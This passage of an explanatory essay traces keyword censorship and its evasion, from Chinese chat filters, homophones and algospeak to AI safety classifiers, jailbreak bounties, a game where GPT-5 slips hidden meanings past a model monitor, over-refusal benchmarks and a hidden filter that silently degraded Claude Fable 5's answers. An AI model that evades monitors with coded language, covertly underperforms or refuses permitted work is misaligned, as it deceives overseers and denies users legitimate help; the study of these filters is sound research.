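During the study, both companies cut most of their blocking lists to a single keyword, while TOM-Skype kept its surveillance lists. This made it harder for coded writers to tell which words were listed. When a message is blocked, the writer can guess that it contained a listed word and try another, much as Russian authors learned from the passages a censor marked. Surveillance gives the writer no such clue, because the message arrives normally while a copy goes to the company.

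The operators also made mistakes. In September 2012 somebody at TOM-Skype added keywords about China's island dispute with Japan, but encrypted them in a format that the program no longer used, so they had no effect. The next day somebody added them again with the same error.

TOM-Skype had about 2 million daily users when the market leader, QQ, had 190 million, so these lists cover a small part of the Chinese internet. Later collections are larger. The Open Technology Fund reports that Citizen Lab researchers recovered 19,464 keywords from three live-streaming services in 2015 and 2016. In *Missing Links*, Citizen Lab reported more than 60,000 censorship rules on eight platforms with search functions. Microsoft's Bing had fewer rules than its Chinese competitor Baidu, but its political rules were broader and affected more search results, so the length of a list is a poor measure of how much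 it censors.

### May 35th and the grass-mud horse

The most inventive entries on the chat programs' lists concern 4 June 1989, when the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing around Tiananmen Square. Chinese speakers often call the event "six-four", after the date. Users had found many other ways to write it, and Crandall and colleagues found these already on the lists:

| Substitute | How it leads to 4 June |
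|---|---|
| VI IV | Roman numerals for six and four |
| 32x2 | The answer is 64 |
| 6.2+2 | 2 June plus two days |
| May 35th | May has 31 days, so its "35th" is 4 June |
| March 96th | March, April and May have 92 days, which leaves four in June |

"May 35th" worked as a screen only until somebody added it to a keyword list, because it just had to avoid the strings "six-four" and "June 4". It is also a very strong marker, since a date that doesn't exist makes the reader stop and count. But people have little reason to write it unless they mean June 4 or *The 35th of May*, a German children's novel by Erich Kästner. A human censor who notices it will soon work it out and can ban it without blocking much else.

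Homophones, words that sound alike, are harder to ban because the substitute may be an ordinary word. Chinese has many of them, and writers can also use words that differ only in tone. According to *The social semiotic of homophone phrase substitution in Chinese netizen discourse* (2016), Chinese speakers have used the device for veiled criticism since ancient times. A program that compares strings doesn't match the substitute because its characters are different, but readers can recover the meaning by saying the phrase aloud or in their heads.

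The best-known homophone is "grass-mud horse", *cao ni ma*, which sounds like an obscene insult about the listener's mother. In 2009 internet users invented an animal with this name, illustrated it with pictures of alpacas, and posted songs in which it fought off river crabs. The written characters are inoffensive, and the marker of a second meaning is that no such animal exists.

The songs soon became so famous that they can't have fooled many officials. Like the Russian flier about a lost dog called Peace, they showed people that censorship existed and that others resented it. A homophone for a politician's name is more practical, because it lets people keep discussing him. The lists contained at least two such versions of the name of Bo Xilai, a Communist Party leader who fell from power in 2012. One used different characters with exactly the same sounds, and the other mixed Chinese characters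 with a Latin letter and a circle.

### What human censors removed

Chinese companies also employed people to read posts after publication, up to 1,000 at a single site. To find out what these readers were looking for, King and colleagues built a system that downloaded posts before the censors reached them, then checked repeatedly to see which ones had disappeared.

The researchers chose 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and collected 3,674,698 posts from 1,382 websites in the first half of 2011. They randomly selected 127,283 of the posts for further analysis. Censors removed about 13 percent of posts on average, usually within a day.

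The researchers then found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each one. For each topic, they compared the share of posts that censors removed during the burst with the share removed at other times. When the event was a protest or something else that might bring people together outside government control, the share was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst. On average, it was 1 point lower for government policies and 4 points lower for other news.

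Censors removed such posts whether they supported the government or attacked it. After the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, a rumour that iodized salt protected people from radiation set off a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province. The rumour had nothing to do with the Chinese government, but censors removed many posts about it. They left up a great deal of harsh criticism of leaders and policies. The two main exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they removed at high rates.

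This study could not rule out other differences between the posts, and it missed anything that a program had stopped before publication. King, Pan and Roberts therefore ran an experiment for *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), submitting 1,200 posts to 100 Chinese sites in the spring and summer of 2013. Native speakers wrote the posts, some supporting the government and some opposing it, about events that did or did not involve collective action. The researchers assigned the posts to accounts at random.

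Writing about a current collective-action event made censorship 20 to 40 percentage points more likely. Supporting or opposing the government made no clear difference.

The experiment also showed how badly the automatic filters sorted posts. Of the 100 sites, 66 held at least some posts for review before publication. They held 40 percent of all the posts, and 63 percent of those never appeared:

**1,200 × 0.40 × 0.63 ≈ 300 posts**

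That is a quarter of everything the researchers submitted. Yet the filters were only slightly more likely to hold posts about collective action than other posts, and they held posts supporting the government a little more often than posts against it. Posts praising a new anti-corruption policy used the word "corruption" more often than posts attacking it, so the filters held more of them. Human readers then decided which posts to censor.

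The researchers also set up their own Chinese social media site, closed to the public, and asked their software supplier how to comply with the rules. The supplier's staff recommended two or three human censors for every 50,000 users.

In the 2013 study, King and colleagues write that clever phrasing cannot get past a human censor. Their data can't establish this, because they collected posts on each topic by searching for keywords. If a writer discussed a protest entirely through hints and the censor missed it, the researchers' search would probably have missed it too, which is the same selection problem that historians face.

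The finding that censors tolerated criticism is also more than ten years old. Regulations of 2019 and 2020 added new categories of forbidden content, such as harming the image of "heroes and martyrs". After the former premier Li Keqiang died in October 2023, Citizen Lab's *Chinese Censorship Following the Death of Li Keqiang* (2023) found new rules against terms that criticised or mourned him. The rules against mourning fit the older explanation, because public grief can draw a crowd. But Citizen Lab calls the motives complex, and critics in 2026 may be less free to speak than they were in 2013.

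### Random homophones on Weibo

Once enough people use a homophone, the censor can add it to the keyword list. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert tried to prevent this in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (2015) by having a program pick a different homophone each time. Speakers of Koalang in Zajdel's *Paradyzja* avoid repeating metaphors for the same reason.

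Their program finds characters that sound like those in a forbidden word, ignoring tone. It combines them into possible substitutes and scores those made of common characters higher, so that readers will know the characters and innocent posts will often contain them. It then chooses at random from the top 20. It also shortens words of four or more characters, since few innocent posts would contain a long substitute.

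To test it, the researchers took 608 posts that censors had previously removed from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. They posted each one again in its original wording and in a version with homophones, using 12 new accounts, and checked for 48 hours whether the posts were still there:

| | Original wording | With homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Posts submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Appeared on the site | 552 | 576 |
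| Removed individually | 31 | 177 |
| Disappeared in another way, such as when Weibo blocked the account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |
| Average life of the individually removed posts | 1.3 hours | 3.9 hours |

The study's headline result, that posts with homophones lasted three times as long, holds only for the posts in the third row, 31 of one kind and 177 of the other. It leaves out the 195 original posts and 62 altered ones that disappeared in other ways. Among all the posts that appeared, the final censorship rate was about the same for both versions. Homophones helped a few more posts get published and seem to have kept some of them up about two and a half hours longer, which could matter for news of a protest that afternoon.

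More than half of the original posts also survived, although censors had removed all of them before. The researchers note that many of the posts were about old news and that their new accounts had no followers. A popular account writing about a current event would probably have attracted more attention.

They also had 22 native Chinese speakers read the altered posts, three to a post. The readers reported difficulty in 52 of 1,824 readings, and at least two of the three readers understood 605 of the 608 posts. But the instructions told them that some words had been replaced with homophones, so they did not need a marker to alert them to the substitutions. Asked for the original words, readers supplied all of them in 30 percent of readings and at least half in 60 percent. Many evidently got the general idea without recovering the exact words.

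The strongest part of the study is its estimate of what the method would cost Weibo. If the company banned every likely homophone of the 422 forbidden words in the study, it would block nearly 20 million innocent posts a day, about a fifth of the total. If employees checked the matches instead, each forbidden word would produce about 47,000 innocent posts a day. At 50 posts a minute, reading them would take more than 15 hours. For all 422 words, the extra work comes to:

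**422 × 47,000 ÷ 50 ÷ 60 ≈ 6,600 hours a day**

This would take about 830 people working eight-hour shifts, almost as many as the 1,000 censors that King and colleagues report as the most at any single site. Hiring them would have been expensive, but a large company could have afforded it, and would have had no reason to do it unless many people used the program.

### Misspelled hashtags on Instagram

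Instagram faced a similar contest over posts that promote eating disorders. People who treated anorexia as a way of life found one another through hashtags, or searchable labels, such as "#proana" (short for "pro-anorexia"). After an exposé in the Huffington Post, Instagram stopped returning results for some of these tags and put warnings on others.

*Thyghgapp* (Chancellor and colleagues, 2016) examines what happened next in 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. The title is one of the misspellings they found, a variant of "thigh gap", which is a space between the thighs that some users treated as a goal. Over time, users invented increasingly elaborate variants of the restricted tags. Posts with these variants attracted 15 to 30 percent more participation and support.

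The study did not test whether readers understood the misspellings, but the responses suggest that they did. Anyone who knows the expression can read "thyghgapp", including parents, journalists and Instagram's staff. The misspelling only had to get past a program that looked for an exact match, so writers and readers needed much less shared knowledge than they would for an Aesopian poem.

Georgia Tech's press release *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help: It Makes It Worse* (2016) reports that posts with the variant tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than those of the wider eating-disorder community. The researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable but showing links to organizations that offer help.

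Their evidence for harm is weaker than the headline. The people who bothered to learn new spellings were probably the most committed members to begin with, so their posts might have been more extreme and more popular without any ban. A rise in the response to each post can also hide a fall in the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban reduces 1,000 posts to 700, while the average number of likes rises from 20 to 25:

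**Before: 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 likes**

**After: 700 × 25 = 17,500 likes**

Each surviving post is 25 percent more popular, but the community as a whole gets less attention.

By 2018 some users had stopped using spelling variants. Flow's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018), an essay by a researcher who had studied these users, reports that they avoided hashtags and other written clues that would connect their posts with eating disorders. Keyword filters can't detect a picture without a caption, but strangers can't find it through a keyword search either.

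### "Unalive" and the life of a code word

Algospeak, from "algorithm", refers to substitute words that people adopt to get around automated moderation. The most familiar is "unalive", which TikTok users wrote and said in place of "kill" or "suicide". Others include "seggs" for "sex" and "corn" for "porn".

Platforms rarely publish their lists, so users have to guess which words will get a post removed or reduce its audience. Some guesses are right. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani et al., 2026) shows a TikTok search for "pornstar" that returns no results, next to a post whose creator spelled out the same idea with three emojis. Users probably also avoid words that no filter blocks, censoring themselves for nothing, as Qing poets may have done when they could not tell which characters were dangerous.

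A new code word hides its meaning well while only a small group knows it. To reach more people, the group has to let the word spread, and then journalists explain it and moderators learn it. "Unalive" became so well known that in 2024 a museum in Seattle used it on a placard about the death of the singer Kurt Cobain. Firoozfar and colleagues write that users usually replace code words once outsiders recognise them. They connect this with the "euphemism treadmill", the linguist Steven Pinker's name for the way a polite substitute picks up the bad associations of the word it replaced.

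"Unalive" is an exception, because people kept using it long after it stopped concealing what they meant. A platform may tolerate a word that everybody understands, perhaps because it sounds milder to advertisers or young viewers. For some speakers it has become a gentler word for suicide.

In a 2026 study, Firoozfar and colleagues examined 1,400 TikTok captions from March to May 2026 and 600 slightly older posts from Bluesky, another social network. Two trained annotators found coded expressions in 44.8 percent of them. The researchers deliberately included many posts with likely code words, so this figure doesn't show how common code is in posts generally. The annotators usually agreed on which posts were coded, so strangers could evidently read much of this language. Their agreement score was 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

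In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) report finding coded language in 19 of 5,391 Chinese-language Google Maps reviews of American restaurants, or 0.35 percent. The "censor" could be a restaurant owner who reads reviews through machine translation and might retaliate against a bad one. One reviewer wrote "newspaper eat" in English, which, translated back into Chinese, sounds like "not tasty" said quickly.

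Even this joke became public when users posted screenshots of such reviews on social media, where one called them "real Chinese encryption", and news sites reported on them. To find more examples, Wan and colleagues put the coded phrases they knew into a dictionary, searched a much larger collection for them, and added any new phrases they found. They collected 900 coded reviews but only 184 different coded expressions. A dictionary search favours phrases that people repeat, but hundreds of reviewers had still reused phrases that a simple keyword list could catch. Language models, the subject of the next section, can also decode some phrases that are on no list.

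### Do filters work by adding friction?

None of the lists described here shut down a subject completely, but a government or company may not need that. So the writers may not always win, although these contests are often described that way: the company bans a word, users invent another, and the list is out of date again.

Margaret Roberts, one of King's co-authors, makes this argument about China in her book *Censored* (2018). She calls the main method "friction", which means making information slightly slower, more expensive or harder to reach. A determined person can still get it, but most people are only mildly interested in politics and have plenty of other things to read, so they move on if a page loads slowly or a search finds nothing. The few who persist are mostly people the government had little hope of persuading, and they become cut off from everyone else. Friction also causes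 less resentment than arrests, because people may not notice it or may blame a bad connection.

Substitute words also make posts harder to find. A reader who comes across "May 35th" can work out its meaning on the spot, but someone searching for posts about the Tiananmen massacre has to know the term beforehand, much as with an open code, and has to learn the next one when censors ban it.

According to Citizen Lab, search engines in China may respond to a sensitive query by showing results only from selected websites. The user sees a normal page of links and may never suspect that anything is missing. The automatic filters in the 2013 experiment sorted posts badly, but King and colleagues note that even incorrect filtering slows communication on many subjects. Censors usually took a day or two to review a held post, and by then readers may have lost interest in the news.

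Friction can backfire when it suddenly interrupts something people already want. In 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. Roberts and the political scientist William Hobbs found that many users installed software to get around the block, which also let them reach other banned sites. Instagram's eating-disorder community may have reacted similarly when the company restricted the community's tags. Its members already knew one another and cared enough to learn new spellings.

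The studies of misspelled tags provide little evidence about newcomers with a passing interest who searched once, found nothing and left. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places* (2024) offers some evidence on the wider effect of moderation by comparing discussions of eating disorders on X (formerly Twitter), Reddit and TikTok. Users on all three expressed worries and looked for support in similar ways. But on platforms with weaker moderation, such as X, groups formed in which users amplified one another's praise of anorexia. The platforms differ in other ways too, so moderation may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that moderation achieves nothing because users can always change the spelling.

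The friction argument fits most of the evidence better than the claim that coded writers always beat the censors. Substitute words work well for people who already know the subject and want to keep talking about it, but they are much worse at reaching anyone else. Over the years, censorship can also reduce the number of people who know the subject. A student in China can work out that May 35th is 4 June by counting the days, but if nobody has told her what happened on 4 June 1989, she still won't know why anyone would hide the date.

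## Classifiers and language models as censors, 2019 to 2026

A company that builds a language model can keep it from learning about a subject, much as censorship can keep a student from learning what happened in 1989. The model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it copied from the web. If the developer removes every page on a subject before training, the model will know little about it, however a user phrases the question. Developers also use two later filters, one to check the user's request and another to check the model's answer.

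The earliest filters were word lists, and most of the recent ones are classifiers. To build a classifier, developers collect examples of forbidden and permitted text, label them, and adjust a program until its scores match the labels. The program can then score new text. The developers choose a threshold and block anything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more forbidden text but also flags more harmless text.

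The history of human censorship suggests that word lists will be easy to evade, that a censor who looks for second meanings will find some that aren't there, and that suspicion of an author will affect how censors read his work. Researchers and companies have now published enough figures on AI filters to check each of these expectations.

### The word list behind C4

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers made from a copy of the web dated April 2019. They removed every page that contained any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally made to keep a search engine from suggesting offensive words as people typed.

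Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the list:

| | Without the list | With the list | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 395 million | 365 million | 30 million (8%) |
| Words and punctuation marks | 198 billion | 156 billion | 42 billion (21%) |

The removed pages averaged about 1,400 words, compared with 430 for the others. A longer page is more likely to contain a listed word, so the list probably filtered partly by length.

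Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage.

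The list also removed some dialects far more often than others. The researchers used a program that estimates which variety of American English a text is closest to:

| Most likely variety | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The program was trained on tweets matched with census data, so it may be less reliable on web pages. It also can't tell who wrote a page. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and some of it clearly arises because the list contains a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed. African American English made up only 0.07 percent of the finished collection, down from about 0.1 percent before the list was applied, as estimated from the removal rate.

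Dodge and colleagues advise against using any such word list on web text. They add that the list also misses hateful or lewd text, because people can write it without using listed words. They expect models trained on the filtered text to perform poorly on text by and about minorities, but they did not test this.

### Lists that call in a classifier

A word list does less damage if it is only used to select documents for closer review. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter meant to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a model. A program first searches each document for listed terms. The great majority contain none and go straight into the training set. A small classifier scores the rest to determine which to remove. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83 percent of the computation needed to train the model.

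Wartime mail examiners had passed odd letters to specialists in the same way. The weakness is also the same, because a document on the forbidden subject that contains no listed term never reaches the classifier. This matters less for training data than for letters or chat messages, since most people who publish a page on virology want readers to find it and have no reason to avoid the usual words. Writers who know about a list and want to evade it can do so easily.

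Filtering the training data is attractive for models that anyone can download, because users can switch off a filter on requests or answers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that restoring knowledge removed in this way takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing safeguards added after training. Developers of biological models have therefore preferred to filter the data. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out those of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

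### Five models and 900 coded reviews

A classifier can replace the informed reader only if it can recover what the writer meant. Wan and colleagues tested this on their collection of 7,744 Chinese restaurant and business reviews, 900 of them coded. They gave five language models a definition of coded language and some examples, then asked them whether each review contained any.

Two measures describe the results:

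**Precision = coded reviews flagged ÷ all reviews flagged**

**Recall = coded reviews flagged ÷ all coded reviews**

The third column combines them into a score called F1, which is high only when both are high:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
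| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The last two are small models that can run on a single computer. The others detected about four in five of the coded reviews, or more, far more than a list of known phrases could detect when the phrases were new.

These precision scores would fall in ordinary use because coded reviews are rare, just as coded letters were rare in the mail that wartime examiners read. If the test covered the whole collection, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the uncoded reviews. Wan's sample of 5,391 ordinary reviews contained 19 coded ones. At the same error rates, the model would flag about 15 of those and some 165 uncoded reviews, so only 8 percent of its flags would be right. The true figure may be higher, since many of the uncoded reviews are in the collection only because a search program picked them out as possibly coded.

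DeepSeek-V3.2 did best at spotting reviews that were entirely gibberish, with an F1 of 0.74, but scored only 0.47 on homophones that are also ordinary phrases, such as "fried chicken" for "super".

Spotting a code is also easier than understanding it. Wan and colleagues asked the models to guess how many stars each reviewer had given, and measured the average squared difference between the guess and the real rating. All five models did worse on coded reviews. The researchers then replaced the coded phrases in the same reviews with their plain meanings, or with a blank:

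| Model | Uncoded reviews | Coded phrases left in | Plain meanings | Blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.16 |

GPT-5-mini did slightly better with a blank in place of the coded phrase, so it apparently got nothing useful from the phrase. DeepSeek-V3.2 did much worse with blanks and no better with plain meanings in place of the codes, which suggests that it already understood most of them.

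Even the people who labelled the reviews disagreed, most often about whether an unusual spelling was a code or regional dialect. One suspicious phrase turned out to be a Beijing expression for pulling strings. The most common code in the collection, with 102 appearances, replaces the word for "of" with a similar-sounding character meaning "drip", usually to sound cute. A model that flags it is scored as correct on the benchmark, even though the writer usually isn't hiding anything.

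### A list of techniques instead of a list of words

Firoozfar and colleagues tried to help models find coded language by describing how codes work. They sorted coded expressions into 11 classes, ranging from altered spelling to roundabout description, according to how the writer hides the meaning and how a reader recovers it. They then asked three models to find coded language in their 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts, with and without this list of techniques in the prompt. They repeated the test on 800 of Wan's Chinese reviews, about half of them coded.

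The table gives the share of texts that each method sorted correctly. The first row shows what a program would score by calling everything uncoded:

| Method | English posts | Chinese reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "not coded" | 55.2% | 51.0% |
| Best word-based program | 68.4% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4, no list of techniques | 78.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with the list | 84.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no list | 82.2% | 71.9% |
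| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the list | 83.2% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek V4, no list | 79.8% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 with the list | 82.8% | 62.9% |

The researchers trained the word-based programs on labelled posts and tested them only on posts found with different search terms. The test posts therefore contained new vocabulary, as posts do when users change their code to get past a keyword filter. This is good evidence for the expectation that lists of words are easy to evade. The language models had only four labelled examples, given in the prompt, and still did much better.

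The list of techniques also led GPT-5.4 to flag more phrases in the English posts. It found 62 percent of the coded phrases instead of 48 percent, but the share of flagged phrases that were actually coded fell from 79 to 71 percent. Firoozfar and colleagues warn against using the method to remove posts automatically. They add that people use coded language to protect themselves as well as to cause harm, and that identifying the technique does not reveal the purpose.

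With the list, GPT-5.4 flagged 94 percent of the posts with altered spelling but only 76 percent of the posts that used roundabout description, the category closest to Aesopian writing.

### Finding 27 events in disguise

An allegory can hide its subject for pages without using any odd words. Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested whether six models would recognise such a subject. They had language models write stories that alluded to 27 historical events without naming the events or the people and places involved. Each of the six models then interpreted the stories in three roles, as a literary critic, a "deep reader" and a historian. Only the historian's instructions mentioned looking for connections with history.

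This is how often each model named the right event:

| Model | Critic | Deep reader | Historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 44.8% | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.8% | 45.0% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 25.9% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.1% | 21.1% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.1% | 5.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 9.3% | 48.9% |

GPT-5 could identify nearly all the events, but in the other two roles it missed between two-fifths and just over half of them. GPT-5-mini went from 5 percent to 63 percent when the instructions changed. The models contained the historical knowledge, but how much of it they applied to a story depended on what the researchers told them to look for. Russian censors also read the same passage differently depending on which statute was in force.

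The test was easier than a real censor's job. The researchers did not intend the stories to be very subtle, and models wrote them, so other models may have found them easy to interpret. Every story also hid an event, so the historian was always right to look for one. The experiment did not measure how often GPT-5 would find an event in a story that hid none, and it did not test human readers.

They did test whether a name changes the interpretation. Some prompts named the story's author, and others named the reader whose part the model was playing. The name suited the event, so a story about Indian history came with a typical Indian name. As a deep reader, GPT-5 found the event in 57 percent of cases with an author's name and 61 percent with a reader's name, up from 45 percent with neither. Across all models and roles, a name significantly improved the result in 18 of 36 comparisons and worsened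 it in one.

A human scholar would also consider an author's background, and doing so helped in this experiment because none of the names were misleading. A censor who relied on names might well find Indian politics in any story signed by an Indian author.

In a second experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as an inquisitor and judged whether stories by another model concerned a banned topic. It had a file describing the author as loyal or disloyal to the state. GPT-5 was the most successful author, getting a hidden meaning past the inquisitor about twice per game of up to ten stories, but it never succeeded when the file described it as disloyal. GPT-5 knew what was in the file and may have written differently because of it, so the inquisitor's suspicion might not explain the whole effect.

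### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more about its filters than most developers have. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The researchers start with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary English. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests then writes example requests and answers for every subject on the list. Other programs translate and reword the examples to add variety. The researchers use the examples to train one classifier for requests and another for answers. The second classifier updates its score with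 every word or piece of a word that Claude writes, and can stop the answer partway through.

For the first test, the company invited 405 people to try to break the system and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards. About 183 of them actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. Nobody found a single method that drew reasonably detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But this version also refused about 44 percent of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Refusing so much made jailbreaks easier to stop, but it also meant that no company could have used the system.

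Later versions were much more selective:

| Version | Refusals | Added computing cost | Result against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, 2025 | About 44% of traffic | Not reported | No method worked on all ten questions |
| Improved, same subjects | About 1.74% of traffic | Not reported | Fewer successes than in the first test |
| Improved, chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | 23.7% | Blocked 95% of test attacks, against 14% without the filter |
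| Successor, 2026 | 0.05% of traffic | About 1% | One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts |

Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38 figure on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. False positives were more common in conversations about chemistry. The researchers consider the list of permitted subjects essential because it gives the classifier examples of harmless text that resembles forbidden text.

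Indirect phrasing has got past filters of this type. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the separate filters with one that scores an answer together with the request that prompted it. The new filter more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but cost 50 percent more to run.

To reduce computation, they added a first stage called a probe. While Claude writes, it produces large sets of internal numbers, and the probe applies a simple formula to them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Claude produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In a trial on a month of real traffic ending on 1 January 2026, the filter recorded its decisions alongside the normal service. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a larger classifier. The system then combined the two scores and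 flagged 0.05 percent of all requests, or one in 2,000.

The two stages work well together partly because they make different mistakes, an advantage the stages of Soviet censorship lacked. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

Some of the progress is less certain than it looks. Anthropic says the new system's rate of false refusals is 0.05 percent, 87 percent lower than the original system's 0.38 percent. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own tests, it refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, so the new design itself accounts for a drop of about a third. In robustness tests, testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on one version and one in 198,000 on the final version. With so few events, the difference could easily be chance.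 All of these figures come from the company that built the filters.

### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much stricter filters. The company had judged the underlying model so capable at hacking and biology that it let only selected partners use it without the filters. The filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the development of advanced AI. If a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead.

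Anthropic reported at the launch that the filters caught some harmless requests but triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. For some subjects the rate was far higher. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" and getting the weaker model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in an AI newsletter, collected results from outside testers:

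| Test | Effect of the filters |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index of ten tests | About 8% of tasks went to the weaker model |
| Agents' Last Exam, long practical tasks | About 35% of tasks refused |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% refused |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | Score of 93% with the weaker model's help, 56% with refusals counted as failures |

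Most of this was deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic set the classifiers to block requests it knew were probably harmless. The company calls this zone a "safety margin" and had never made it so wide. A request had to look clearly safe to get through. The Russian statute of 1826 treated doubtful passages in much the same way.

The company went further with biology and blocked almost the entire subject at launch. A question about protein has no hidden meaning, so the block was closer to the wartime ban on chess games in the mail than to over-reading. Because the block was so broad, the filter did not have to distinguish dangerous questions from safe ones.

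The filters did their main job. According to the model's system card, a technical report Anthropic published with it, Fable 5 with its filters on performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because Opus 4.8 was answering them.

A reported failure soon made the filters stricter. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify flaws in software, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic withdrew it for all users. The company's own tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws, but it still trained a new classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

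Anthropic had more to lose by letting something through than by blocking too much, because one known bypass took its best public model off the market for over two weeks. Tsarist censors had a similar incentive, but Anthropic also had paying customers who could complain or leave. In August, it rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the changes cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

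One filter was originally hidden: when a request seemed to concern building advanced language models, Fable 5 was to give a worse answer without telling the user. After two days of protest, Anthropic made this filter visible too, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". The company explained its original choice in a statement that Willison, a software developer, quotes on his blog. Visible safeguards "can be probed", it wrote, so they take longer to make robust, while hidden ones can be aimed at a narrower target and cause few false positives. TOM-Skype's silent surveillance had the same advantage. But while the filter was hidden, users of Fable 5 couldn't tell whether a bad answer was the model's best effort.

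### Harmless requests that models refuse

False positives come from models as well as from separate filters, because developers also train models to refuse. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the two separately for Claude Opus 5, using OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. The filter blocked 17.4 percent of them, and the model refused another 6.2 percent in its own words. Together they stopped nearly a quarter of the requests, and the filter accounted for about three-quarters of those refusals. The requests were written to be tempting to refuse, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary conversations.

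*RefusalBench* (2026) did something similar with biology. Its harmless requests were written to be legitimate research questions, and three of the models tested refused more than half of them. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent of the harmless requests but only 51.9 percent of the borderline ones. A merely cautious model should have refused more of the borderline requests, so this pattern suggests that GPT-5.5 was reacting to something other than the degree of danger, perhaps the topic or the wording.

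Researchers can also misread refusals. A common way to count them is to check whether an answer begins with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", which is itself a keyword filter. The study of door-in-the-face requests compared this method with a judgment of the whole answer:

| Model | Refusals by opening phrase | Refusals by judging the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 32.8% | 20.9% |
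| Claude Opus 5 | 7.0% | 11.5% |

Judged by the list of opening phrases, GPT-5 mini refused almost five times as often as Opus 5, but the fuller judgment puts the ratio at less than two. GPT-5 mini often opened with an apology and then answered anyway, while Opus 5 refused in more conversational wording that was not on the list. Neither model was trying to avoid the list, so a list of phrases can fail badly even without deliberate evasion.

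### Who is asking

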